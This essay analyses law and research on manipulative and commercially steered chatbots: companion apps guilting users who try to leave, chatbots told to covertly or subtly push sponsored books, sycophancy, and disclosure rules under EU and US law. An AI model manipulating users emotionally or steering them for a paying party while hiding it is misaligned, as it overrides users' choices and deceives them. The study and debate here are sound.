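All the participants who talked to Jessie knew that it was an AI, so they would have learned nothing new from the label that Article 50 requires. But no group saw a notice about the tactic itself. A notice such as "this app is trying to keep you talking" might have made a difference, especially for the hint that there was one more thing, which relies on curiosity. The cruder tactics hardly need a notice, since anyone can see what a character is doing when it grabs the user's arm. People who only read the exchange rated all five replies that used a tactic as more manipulative than the neutral one.

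When the researchers repeated the test of the "one more thing" reply with 1,160 people, the reply made them more curious but did not change their expected enjoyment, so enjoyment does not explain why they stayed. The researchers also examined 250 conversations in which people had answered one of the five manipulative replies. In about three-quarters of these, the person said again that they wanted to leave, and in 43% they answered politely. Much of what a company would record as engagement therefore came from people trying to leave without being rude.

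Each of them lost little time, about a minute and a half at most on average. The study does not measure the effect of going through this every night for a year, or establish whether developers wrote these replies into their apps or the models picked them up in training. The pattern of backlash is still worrying. People objected most to the neediness and the grabbing, while the tactic that held them longest made them no more inclined to stop using the app, so companies that respond to complaints would drop the crude tactics and keep the effective one.

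### Laws that do not require a false belief

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has banned certain manipulative systems since February 2025, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. To establish a breach, an authority has to work through five conditions:

- The system uses "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". Only the subliminal kind has to escape notice. The Act's preamble expressly includes techniques that people are aware of but cannot control or resist.
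- It has "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting someone's behaviour. A company therefore cannot escape by showing that it did not aim at this. The word "purposefully" points the other way, but the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices accept that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it.
- It does so by "appreciably impairing" people's ability to make an informed decision. Here a company can argue that disclosure helps it, since the daughter who has read the notice is in one sense well informed. The best answer is that the clause protects an ability, and facts are of little use to someone too upset to weigh them.
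- It causes them to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm" to them or to somebody else. The guidelines include physical, psychological and financial harm, and consider how severe and lasting it is.

The last condition rules out most everyday cases. Neither a woman who buys an unnecessary history book nor someone who stays in a chat for another 90 seconds has suffered significant harm. The Act can consider harm that builds up over time, but Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, doubts that this will be enough for therapeutic chatbots, which may worsen a person's mental state over months through conversations that each seem insignificant.

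Article 5(1)(b) depends even less on what the user knows. It bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to "age, disability or a specific social or economic situation" with the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour. It does not mention a manipulative technique or an informed decision, but it still requires significant harm. It most obviously protects children and people in severe poverty. Loneliness, which is important for companion apps, is a harder case. The Commission's guidelines suggest that it is too general to count as a specific social situation, but that exploiting it could still fall under point (a).

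Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a practice can be aggressive without causing significant harm. It must be likely to significantly impair the average consumer's freedom of choice and so lead her to make a different decision about a product. Authorities consider the practice's timing and persistence, among other factors. Two of the practices the Directive bans outright closely resemble the farewell tactics. A trader may not tell a consumer that the trader's job or livelihood will be in jeopardy if she does not buy, even if this is true. A trader also may not give her the impression that she cannot leave the premises until she has signed a contract.

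Neither entry fits a chatbot exactly, because a chatbot has no livelihood and an app is not premises. An authority would probably have to use the general test and show that the tactic affected a decision about a product. The Commission's 2021 guidance on the Directive makes this easier because it treats continuing to use a service as such a decision. Persistent appeals to a user who has said goodbye three times might then count as aggressive, even if she understood them perfectly.

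American law relies on a test of unfairness, which Congress put into the FTC Act in 1994. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, if they cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves, and if benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Disclosure is relevant to the second condition, because people can often avoid what they know about, but a disclosed practice can still be unfair. In an example from the FTC's 1980 statement on unfairness, a customer had no false beliefs about her furnace, but sellers took it apart for inspection and refused to reassemble it until she signed a service contract.

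The farewell tactics would be a difficult unfairness case. A small injury to a great many people can be substantial, so a minute lost by each of several million users might count, and money spent on subscriptions would be easier to prove. But under the 1980 statement, emotional impact alone will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. The company would also point to the button marked "End Conversation" to argue that users could leave. The FTC could answer that the company takes advantage of users' politeness, which is "an obstacle to the free exercise of consumer decisionmaking", though this would stretch the idea a long way. The third part of the test is the easiest for the agency. The company could say that its app relieves loneliness, but Flourish suggests that an app can provide company without guilt.

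### Asking the influencer, or asking the user

Since these laws cover only serious cases, developers' own rules may affect more conversations. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Claude should not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's rational agency, and should appeal to emotion only when this is accurate and relevant. The constitution also says that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it "wouldn't be comfortable disclosing", something has probably gone wrong. Businesses that build on Claude are not allowed to use it against their own users through false urgency, threats or emotional exploitation.

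This test requires only imagined disclosure. It is better at catching methods that depend on secrecy than at catching open pressure. A chatbot could hardly say "I have nothing to tell you, but if I hint that I do, you will stay", because saying so would make the hint useless. But one of Sunstein's examples is a father who urges his adult child to visit by mentioning the years he spent raising the child and how little time he may have left. Many such fathers would happily admit what they were doing. A company that regards guilt as ordinary marketing would be equally willing to admit using it, so the test works only if the influencer already has decent standards. The constitution's separate rules on emotion and psychological weakness would still prohibit the birthday message, however openly the operator announced it.

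OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public rules for its models, bars the assistant from steering users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own". The methods this rules out include psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis. The assistant also may not adopt revenue for OpenAI as a goal in itself. The rule against an agenda is useful for an assistant that OpenAI runs, but it fits the shopping chatbot less well because the agenda there belongs to the operator and the publisher.

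Both documents could matter in court. A company that tells the public its model does not manipulate people has made a claim about its product. If it knowingly trains the model to manipulate people, the FTC could bring an ordinary deception case without proving unfairness.

Another test is whether the user would endorse the influence afterwards. Anthropic's constitution applies a similar test when it describes acceptable reliance on Claude as the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". Carroll and colleagues suggest that platforms ask people in advance how much time they want to spend, and afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. Sunstein says a "justified sense of ex post betrayal" is often a mark of manipulation. Such a test leaves the judgement to the person affected, so a regulator need not decide what is good for her.

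Successful influence can make people approve of it. A man who has given up his friends for a companion app may sincerely say that he is glad he did. Sunstein avoids this problem with the word "justified", but only by having someone else judge whether a person has reason to feel betrayed. It helps to ask people what they want before the influence can change their answer. For example, a user could tell the app at eight o'clock that she wants to stop at ten. In the farewell experiments, the researchers told participants when to say goodbye, but in ordinary use people say it because they want to go. Since they have already stated their preference, it is hard to defend an app that tries to overturn it by claiming that they would approve later.

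### Whether "manipulation" is too vague to enforce

Companies can reasonably object that nobody can tell them in advance what counts as manipulation. Sunstein's earlier article begins with a scene from the television series *Mad Men*, in which an advertising man sells a slide projector by making his clients long for their childhood. A rule against bypassing reflection would seem to ban that pitch, along with most perfume advertisements. Carroll and colleagues, who want manipulation addressed, concede that existing definitions are either too vague to apply or hard to carry over from one field to another. They also find no agreed way to measure an AI system's intent. In the United States, a vague rule about how a chatbot may speak would also face free-speech objections.

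One reply is to ban particular practices and leave the definition of manipulation to philosophers. Sunstein (2025), in *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*, argues for a moral right but expects a general legal right to be vague and too broad. He would begin with the worst cases, which amount to theft, such as hidden terms and automatic enrolment in programmes that take people's money and time. The European list of banned practices already works this way. A similar entry might forbid a companion app from pleading with a user to stay after she says goodbye. An inspector could check this in an afternoon. The two researchers who classified the apps' replies to farewells agreed almost perfectly, which suggests that people can apply narrow descriptions consistently, although these two had devised the categories themselves.

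Another reply is that the law can take account of a system's role. As Sunstein points out, everyone understands that an advertisement is meant to sell something, which makes its appeals to mood less objectionable. A companion or an adviser, however, presents itself as on the user's side. A rule limited to systems in those roles would not cover perfume advertisements. Regulators could also look at what a company rewards. If it tests ten farewells and keeps the one that delays users longest, its test results show that the farewell is meant to delay them, and regulators don't have to look for intentions inside the model.

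A list of banned tactics will always be out of date, because a company whose chatbot may not plead with users to stay can have it hint that there is more to say. The Directive therefore backs its list with general clauses, which have to be somewhat vague. They would be hard to apply to a chatbot's hint that it has one more thing to say. That tactic kept people in the conversation longest and annoyed them least, but a friend might also say the same thing when leaving. Because the friend usually does have something more to say, an investigator could start by checking whether the chatbot did.

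## The view that reasonable users already know enough

Under all the views so far, companies would have to do more for their users, even if only by adding a line of text. Some people think the law should mostly leave chatbots alone, because a reasonable adult already knows enough about them. She knows that they make mistakes and that a company designed them to behave in a certain way. Warnings on the screen remind her about the mistakes, and if she dislikes the design, she can easily switch to a rival's chatbot.

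People who hold this view would let the FTC sue if the shopping chatbot falsely told the woman that nobody had paid for the recommendation. But they object when the agency infers a promise that no company made, or protects users from a misunderstanding without showing that anyone has it.

### Warnings, rivals and repeat customers

The idea is much older than chatbots. Dickinson (2025), in *Consumer Rights and Algorithms*, describes two duties that have survived centuries of change in consumer law: sellers must deal honestly, and buyers must look out for their own interests. He thinks sellers' concern for their reputations and the threat of lawsuits provide most of the deterrence against sharp practice, and that regulators are useful where these fall short.

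The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) applies similar reasoning to chatbots in its comment on the FTC's 2026 proposal. It quotes warnings from six providers. OpenAI says that accuracy "will never reach 100%", Anthropic tells users in its terms to confirm answers independently before relying on them, and Google advises against using Gemini for medical, legal or financial advice. Since no provider promises perfect accuracy or complete neutrality, ICLE sees little reason to think that a reasonable consumer expects either. It also doubts that a slogan such as "truth-seeking AI companion" could outweigh these much more specific warnings.

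On this view, competition is also supposed to protect users. Companies advertise their chatbots as more accurate or more neutral than others, and users can test those claims and switch. ICLE cites Google, which quickly revised its chatbot in 2024 after the public criticized its ideologically charged false outputs. Purnell and Thierer (2026), writing for a free-market think tank in *Comments of the R Street Institute*, add that users can get help from outsiders. For example, The Washington Post tested chatbots for political bias in June 2026, much as reviewers tell players about a video game's politics.

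The FTC's 1983 statement gives this argument some official support, because it calls for caution in enforcement where a product is inexpensive, often used and easy to judge. Many chatbots are free, and people use them daily. For many tasks, the user can also see at once whether the answer is good, for example by running the code. Mistaken enforcement can also do harm. ICLE warns that an overbroad approach could lead companies to tell consumers less. Dickinson reports that Europe's privacy law reduced tracking but also made searching harder for consumers and led to fewer new apps and more concentrated markets.

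All this is persuasive about faults that users can see. Anyone could look at what Google's chatbot had produced and complain about it. But the warnings don't mention hidden payments, and newspaper reporters would struggle to detect them by asking the chatbot questions, because they would not know which titles publishers had paid for.

Dickinson's account allows a role for the FTC here. He accepts that regulators are useful where sellers know things that buyers don't, and he describes the rule requiring influencers to disclose payments from brands as a way to help consumers protect themselves. So a person could favour restraint in general and still want the operator to disclose the publisher's payment.

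### Walters v. OpenAI

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, an American court gave considerable weight to warnings about accuracy. The case appears to be the first lawsuit to allege that a chatbot produced defamatory content, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025).

In May 2023 a journalist named Frederick Riehl was researching a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had brought against the attorney general of Washington state. According to *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), a case summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, Riehl pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT, which summarized them accurately. He then gave it a link to the document. ChatGPT replied that it could not reach the internet, but it produced a summary after he tried several more times. In this summary, the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of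 embezzling the foundation's money. None of that was true, and Walters sued OpenAI.

In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason, of a Georgia trial court, ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She gave three grounds, each of which would have been enough:

- ChatGPT's reply was not defamatory, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken it as stating "actual facts" about Walters.
- Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. He offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently, and the judge refused to treat releasing a chatbot that sometimes errs as negligent in itself. As a public figure he had to prove even more, namely that OpenAI knew the statement was false or was aware that it probably was.
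- He had suffered no damage, as he admitted under oath.

The first ground, which matters most for deception, rested partly on general warnings. One, which OpenAI quoted in a court filing, appeared just below the text box: "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts." ChatGPT also gave more specific warnings during the conversation. It said that it could not open the link and that its knowledge ended in September 2021, well before the lawsuit began.

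The ground also depended on what Riehl already knew. Goldman points out in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that Riehl sat on the foundation's board. He had the real complaint in front of him, and he had seen ChatGPT give "flat-out fictional responses" before. Within about an hour and a half, he established that the accusation was false.

Defamation law protects the person a statement is about and deception law protects the person who reads it, but both depend on how a reasonable reader would take the words in context. In *Walters*, the judge read the false summary together with the warnings and ChatGPT's earlier replies, much as the FTC reads a whole advertisement for its net impression. If the FTC accused a company of implying that its chatbot is always right, the company could reasonably cite the case.

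It would help much less in other cases. Few users know as much as Riehl did about the subject of their question, and the FTC need only show that a practice is likely to mislead a significant minority of reasonable users. The agency also doesn't have to prove fault, so the second ground has no equivalent in a deception case. Goldman, a law professor, thinks the lawsuit was too weak to offer much guidance. He also notes that if general disclaimers are enough to defeat a claim like this, there is little point in bringing another.

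AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) defends the result because it gives companies a reason to warn users and reduce errors, and gives journalists a reason to check what a chatbot tells them. That seems right for hallucinations. But ChatGPT invented the embezzlement by accident, so the court did not have to consider a chatbot that was doing what its operator wanted.

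### A customer who did not have to double-check

A Canadian tribunal was more generous to the user in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that he could buy a ticket at once and claim the reduction within 90 days, but it linked to a page that said the airline did not give the reduction after a trip. Air Canada refused to pay and argued that he could have followed the link.

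The British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a page or a chatbot. Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not, so he did not have to check one against the other.

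Neither decision binds courts elsewhere, and negligent misrepresentation is also different from deception. Still, the two outcomes are reasonably consistent. Riehl asked a general-purpose chatbot about a lawsuit he already understood, while Moffatt asked an airline about its own fares. It makes sense to expect a user who has the facts to check more than a customer who is asking the company that has them.

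The case of the paid book is closer to *Moffatt*. The operator knows about the publisher's payment because it signed the contract, but the woman has no way to find out. She is worse off than Moffatt, who at least had a link to follow.

### Whether designing a chatbot is a form of editing

Some supporters of restraint argue that even if users misunderstand chatbots, the First Amendment limits what the government can do about it. ICLE says companies exercise editorial judgement when they choose training material and set policies for a model's answers, and it compares chatbots with search engines. In 2014 a federal court held that New York could not apply its anti-discrimination law to Baidu, a Chinese search engine accused of censoring pro-democracy material, because the law would interfere with Baidu's editorial discretion. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, makes a similar argument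 about OpenAI's Model Spec, whose rules on what ChatGPT should refuse and which sources it should trust resemble a social media platform's moderation policy.

Both organizations rely on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large platforms could remove or demote posts. The majority said that a platform is expressing itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts in its main feed, and that the government may not interfere to get a better balance of views. Fentonmiller applies this reasoning to the FTC's proposal: "What the FTC calls 'steering' is what the Supreme Court calls editing."

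But the Court in *Moody* did not finally decide whether either law was constitutional. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. In a footnote that the ACLU discusses, the Court left open whether feeds that respond only to how users behave online deserve the same protection as feeds that apply a platform's own standards. Justice Barrett, writing separately, questioned whether a platform that handed moderation over to an AI tool would still be making a human's expressive choice. A developer that decides how its model should discuss abortion looks a lot like an editor, but one that lets training find whatever keeps people talking looks more like a platform whose feed responds only to user behavior.

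The argument is even weaker for the paid book, because a recommendation that a publisher paid for is probably commercial speech, like an advertisement. Commercial speech gets less protection than other speech, and the government may ban it if it is misleading. ICLE accepts that the FTC can pursue false factual claims in marketing, and the ACLU welcomes the FTC's cases on false advertising and misleading endorsements. The ACLU also says that using a model to screen tenants or job applicants is conduct that states can regulate, so discrimination by such a model is not protected speech.

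The argument is strongest on ideology, which the FTC's proposal emphasizes. In 2004 the agency declined to challenge Fox News over its slogan "Fair and Balanced". Fentonmiller recounts that the FTC's chairman, Timothy Muris, said a challenge would have required the agency to evaluate the news itself, a task that the First Amendment leaves to the public. Fentonmiller's other example is Truthly, a chatbot that openly promotes a Catholic worldview and also promises to tell the truth. He fears that the FTC could find the promise and the disclosure hard to reconcile, and charge a religious chatbot with deception for giving religious answers. The FTC should lose such a case, because people who choose an openly Catholic chatbot have little reason to complain about Catholic answers.

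Purnell and Thierer would extend this to chatbots in general, since video games also carry unstated political values. The comparison is a bit strained, because a player sees a game's values on the screen as she plays, while someone who asks a chatbot about pensions sees only the answer and would have to compare it with others to notice any slant.

### Which disclosures the government may require

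The FTC would let companies steer their systems as long as they disclose it. Critics reply that making a company describe its own views also restricts its speech. In a joint comment with two other groups, the digital rights organization EFF (2026) says the disclaimers would make the constitutional problem worse.

The Supreme Court set out the basic rule in *Zauderer* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Court allowed the state to require that disclosure. It held that the government may require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms of a service if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome.

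In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) the Court showed the limits of the *Zauderer* rule. California had ordered licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice about low-cost services available from the state, including abortion. The Court found that the rule did not apply, because the notice did not describe the centres' own services and abortion was a controversial subject. The Court also struck down a requirement that unlicensed centres post a notice saying they were unlicensed, even though this was a plain fact, partly because the state had required the notice in as many as thirteen languages and partly because it had not shown that anyone was confused.

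A notice such as "The publisher paid us to recommend this book" should pass easily because it states a fact about the operator's own service in one line, and nobody disputes what it means. A label identifying a machine should pass too, although a state that requires reminders every few hours may have to show that they correct a real misunderstanding. A notice such as "this model puts equity ahead of accuracy" is much more doubtful, since many developers would deny that the two conflict. The ACLU points out that courts have repeatedly rejected laws that make platforms state their policy views on politically charged topics. It also objects that the FTC's standard, which requires notices prominent enough to change what consumers expect, leaves the agency a great deal of discretion.

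### What people believe about chatbots

If the government has to show that people are confused, their actual beliefs matter a great deal. The National Consumer Law Center (2026) reports a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll that supports the case for restraint, in which 76% of Americans said they could trust AI only some of the time or hardly ever. The Center also cites a database that listed 1,797 legal decisions involving AI-invented material in July 2026. Such stories have received wide coverage, so most people have probably heard that chatbots make things up.

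But 21% of those polled thought they could trust AI most or almost all of the time, which is more than the 10% to 15% that has sometimes been enough to count as deception. The share may well be higher among regular users, since people who distrust a product tend to use it less. General distrust also does not always lead to caution. Many of the people who cited AI-invented cases in court were lawyers, who had strong reasons to check them.

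People know much less about how chatbots produce their answers. In a 2025 poll by the Searchlight Institute, a Washington think tank, nearly half of American adults thought that ChatGPT looks up an exact answer in a database, and about a fifth thought it follows a script of prewritten replies. Someone who imagines a database may accept that it contains errors, but she is unlikely to think that a company has trained the system to prefer some answers over others. This weakens the comparison with editing, because newspaper readers know that newspapers have editors, while many chatbot users apparently don't know that a company shapes the answers they get.

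People also find it hard to judge whether a particular answer is correct. Steyvers and colleagues, in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), showed participants a model's answers to multiple-choice questions, with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Participants generally overestimated the model's accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even though the answers were no more accurate. A warning that answers may be wrong does little to correct this, because it applies equally to every answer.

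There is less evidence about whom people think a chatbot serves. The ACLU cites a British survey in which 91% of adults said AI systems should treat people fairly, and the National Consumer Law Center cites an American survey in which 75% wanted companies to prove that systems used for housing, loans and jobs do not discriminate. Both surveys measure what people want from AI. Someone can want a fair chatbot but suspect that theirs isn't, so neither survey shows what users expect when a shopping chatbot recommends a book.

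### The claim that nine in ten users do not check

The FTC supports its claim about trust with a figure that has changed as publications repeated it. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) reports the agency as saying that consumers accept outputs without independent fact-checking more than 90% of the time. In PPC Land's version, over 90% of users do no further fact-checking. The FTC took the figure from a Forbes column headlined "Anthropic: 91% of Users Do Not Fact-Check AI", which took it from Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index* (February 2026).

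Anthropic's researchers examined 9,830 conversations on Claude.ai for signs of 11 habits that they associate with using AI well. In about 91% of the conversations, they saw no sign that the user had checked a fact. This is a share of conversations, not of users or answers. A user who checks only the important answers could account for several of those conversations, and so, presumably, could a user who asked for something with no facts to check, such as a poem.

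The researchers also could not see what people did after they left the chat. The National Consumer Law Center quotes their caution that users might be running code, testing an app or showing a draft to a colleague. This is a serious gap if most checking happens outside the chat, as Anthropic's *How people check Claude's work* suggests. When the company asked 129 participants in its Claude Academy courses how they check answers, they mostly described comparing the answers with something external. People who take a course on using Claude are probably more careful than most, so this does not show that ordinary users check much. Still, the 91% figure can't be read as the share of users who never check.

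In the Index, users gave Claude more detailed instructions when they had it make something, such as a document or a piece of code, than they did in other conversations. But the share of these conversations with fact-checking was 3.7 percentage points lower, a large drop when only about 9% of all conversations showed any. People may have tested these products elsewhere, or a finished-looking document may seem to need less checking.

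Even an exact count of how often users check a chatbot's answers would not show what they believe, since someone may skip checking because little depends on the answer or because she doesn't know how. The Claude Academy participants named lack of expertise in the subject as the biggest barrier to checking. This is a problem for any warning that tells users to check for themselves, since people often ask a chatbot about things they don't understand.

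## Does disclosure protect people choosing what to buy?

A notice that a publisher paid for a recommendation requires less of a user than a warning about mistakes. She needs no expertise and does not have to check anything, only to trust the recommendation somewhat less. Defenders of labels expect her to do this, as she would with a salesman on commission, and the FTC's proposal to allow disclosed steering depends on her doing so. Critics expect disclosure to change little, because a shopper who knows about the payment still has to choose a book from the chatbot's descriptions, which the payment has already influenced.

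### An experiment with paid books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested a case very close to that of the paid book. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, which they expected to receive. The software picked one in five of the displayed books at random to be "sponsored", so sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the others, and people choosing without steering would take one about 20% of the time.

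Each participant shopped in one of five ways:

- On a search page that listed sponsored books first, with no label.
- With a chatbot that showed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally.
- With a chatbot that had instructions to push the sponsored book hard and never mention the sponsorship.
- With a chatbot that pushed just as hard, but with a warning beforehand that it would promote some products and a "Sponsored" label on each of them.
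- With a chatbot that had instructions to push the sponsored book so subtly that nobody would notice.

The chatbots ran on five leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The researchers found no significant differences between the models within any group. In the table, "named the right books" is the average share of a participant's suspicions that were correct. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. The last column shows how many people kept their book when the researchers offered them a dollar instead, before and after they learned what the experiment was about.

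| Way of shopping | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Named the right books | Kept the book, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1%, 31.8% |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3%, 27.0% |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6%, 32.4% |
| Persuading chatbot with warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.8%, 33.8% |
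| Subtly persuading chatbot | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2%, 33.0% |

Putting the catalogue behind a neutral chatbot instead of a search page made no statistically significant difference. Instructing the chatbot to persuade raised sponsored choices to 41.2 percentage points above the level expected by chance. The warning and labels reduced them by 5.7 points, about a seventh of that excess.

Even that reduction of a seventh is uncertain. The difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers' 95% interval, adjusted for the number of comparisons they made, runs from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8. The labels may have done nothing or removed a little over a third of the steering. They very probably did not remove half of it, which is roughly what a defender of labels would need. The two groups also belonged to separate studies, which the researchers ran about two weeks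 apart, so something other than the labels could have affected the comparison.

### Why the labels did so little

The chatbots rarely made outright false claims about sponsored books. Instead, they praised those books extravagantly, described them at much greater length, and linked them to tastes the participant had mentioned. They added caveats to the other books or described them in a flat line or two.

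The researchers looked at which of these habits were most common in conversations that ended with a sponsored choice. Two of the three that stood out, caveats and flat descriptions, concerned the unsponsored books. This does not prove that the habits caused the choices, because the models picked their own tactics to suit each conversation. But if they did, that would help explain the result, since the label was on the promoted book while much of the steering was in what the chatbot wrote about the other books. A shopper who sensibly discounted the praise for the sponsored history might still believe that the alternative was dry.

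When asked whether they had noticed "any bias" in the recommendations, only four in ten participants in the labelled group said yes. The others may still have seen the labels, since someone could see that a book was sponsored without thinking of the chatbot as biased. Salvi and colleagues suspect that many participants saw the labels but did not connect them with the advice. In a copy test, participants would have been asked whether anyone had paid for the recommendation. The difference between noticing payment and perceiving bias matters legally, because a shopper who knows about the payment and doesn't mind is not deceived about it.

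When the chatbot pushed sponsored books hard without mentioning the sponsorship, more than three-quarters of participants noticed nothing. Those who did notice usually named the right books. A company therefore can't count on users to notice that it is steering them, even when the steering is fairly crude.

### Whether the payment mattered to the shoppers

A hidden payment also has to be material, and the dollar offer gives some evidence on this. After participants had chosen between keeping their book and taking a dollar, the researchers told them about the experiment and which books were sponsored, then let them choose again. Of the about 152 people in the unlabelled persuading chatbot group who had kept their book, 26 (about one in six) now took the dollar. In the search group, 10 out of about 133 did.

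The information changed what some people did with a book they had already chosen. It is much harder to say how many would have chosen a different book, because nobody could switch. A participant who wished she had taken the unsponsored novel could only give up having a book. Almost two-thirds of participants had already taken the dollar, so their second choice reveals very little. The figures also include people who had resisted the steering and had less reason to change their minds. This suggests that the drop understates how much the payment mattered. But participants also learned that they had been in a study of manipulation, which is more upsetting than learning about a payment, and some may have been reacting to that.

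The most puzzling result is in the labelled group, where the share who kept their book also fell by five points, although these participants had been shown the warning and the labels. If they already knew everything they cared about, the debriefing should have changed very little. They may have overlooked the labels, or they may have minded the payment less than the chatbot's methods, which the word "Sponsored" doesn't describe.

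An operator could argue in its defence that leaving the information out made no difference, because the main result shows that people who had it chose much as others did. This argument would weaken the case for requiring labels when they work badly. But a label that people don't take in is a poor test of whether they would care about the payment, and the results do not rule out an effect of 10 or 15 points. The FTC could still argue that the payment concerns a central characteristic of the chatbot.

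The stakes were also low. Most participants preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40, so they can't have wanted their choice very much. Someone buying a laptop or a pension might read a label more carefully, or might rely on the chatbot even more because the subject is difficult. The experiment was too short to show whether people learn to distrust a chatbot that keeps recommending sponsored products.

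### What other tests of labels have found

An earlier experiment suggested that people overlook labels in chatbots. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, had 179 people use a chatbot for tasks such as planning meals and writing cover letters. For some of them, the chatbot worked products into its answers, either with no label or with a small blue "Sponsored" link in the corner. About half of those shown the link did not notice it, and hardly anyone clicked it.

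The ads did not make the chatbot seem worse, at least when nobody had pointed them out. People who got unlabelled ads from the better of the two models rated its answers as more credible and helpful than people who got no ads did. Some mistook the product links for references to reliable sources. People who got the "Sponsored" link trusted the chatbot less.

This was one small label, modelled on existing ones, and the researchers did not present it as the best possible design. A bigger one would presumably work better, as it did in the Danish experiment with online marketplaces. But awareness may not change what people buy. Tang and colleagues measured what people thought of the chatbot, not what they bought, and Salvi's participants mostly kept choosing sponsored books even with a label on each one and a warning beforehand.

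Several newer studies also find that disclosure lowers trust. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) cites an experiment by Qin and colleagues in which an advertising disclosure on a product people had asked for made the AI seem less neutral. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tests an interface that exposes an AI's manipulative tactics. People who used it rated the AI's good intentions much lower on average (3.5) than people who did not (5.0).

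People who trust a chatbot less may still be just as influenced by it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested warnings about a chatbot that tells users what they want to hear. The warnings slightly reduced people's trust in the chatbot and their belief in its objectivity, but did not reduce its influence on them. A survey showing that shoppers have become more suspicious would therefore be weak evidence that a label protects them. However, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing an intention to persuade does reduce persuasion.

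### When disclosure makes the adviser worse

Labels can also change what sellers do. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of the coins in a jar. Each person got a suggestion from an adviser who had seen the jar close up. Some advisers earned more if the person's estimate was accurate, and others earned more if it was high.

Advisers with an incentive to be accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those with an incentive to push estimates up suggested about $20 if the incentive was secret and about $24 if it was disclosed. People who knew about the incentive did discount the advice, but too little to make up for the extra exaggeration, so their estimates were worse than if they hadn't known. The researchers proposed that advisers feel freer to exaggerate once they have given fair warning, and also exaggerate to offset the discount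 they expect.

Later work has limited this finding. Ismayilov and Potters (2013) ran a similar experiment and stated the result in their title, *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps*. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest, and more of them avoided one when they would have to disclose it. That is probably the most hopeful result for the paid book. An operator that would be embarrassed to print "the publisher paid us" next to its recommendations might stop taking the money, which would help shoppers who never read labels.

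It isn't clear that any of this applies to software, which doesn't need to feel justified before it exaggerates. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, the labelled chatbots used nearly the same tactics as the unlabelled ones, except that they sometimes presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality, turning the disclosure into advertising. A system that learns from its sales might come to do this much more often.

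The company behind a chatbot can also change how it sells in response to a labelling rule. Suppose it now steers customers gently because it is afraid they will notice. If the law requires a label, it loses that reason to hold back and might as well push hard. Within one study, the subtle chatbot, which had to avoid suspicion, got 40.7% of people to choose a sponsored book, while the openly labelled one got 55.5%, a significant difference. On these figures, the company's customers would know more about the payment and buy more sponsored books.

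### How companies present chatbot advertising now

Ji and colleagues report that ChatGPT's ads had reached $1 billion in annualized revenue by the end of August 2026. OpenAI announced in January that it would label ads clearly and keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers, and it says the ads do not influence those answers. When the ads launched in February, OpenAI said people could avoid them by paying for a higher tier or accepting fewer free messages a day.

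If OpenAI keeps its promise that advertisers won't influence ChatGPT's answers, ChatGPT does not resemble the persuading chatbot in the experiment. A "Sponsored" label can also protect users more easily when the ad is separate from the answer, because they can ignore the ad and still read the answer. The promise itself gives users some protection too, because if advertisers did influence the answers, OpenAI would have made a false express claim, which is far easier to prosecute than a failure to disclose.

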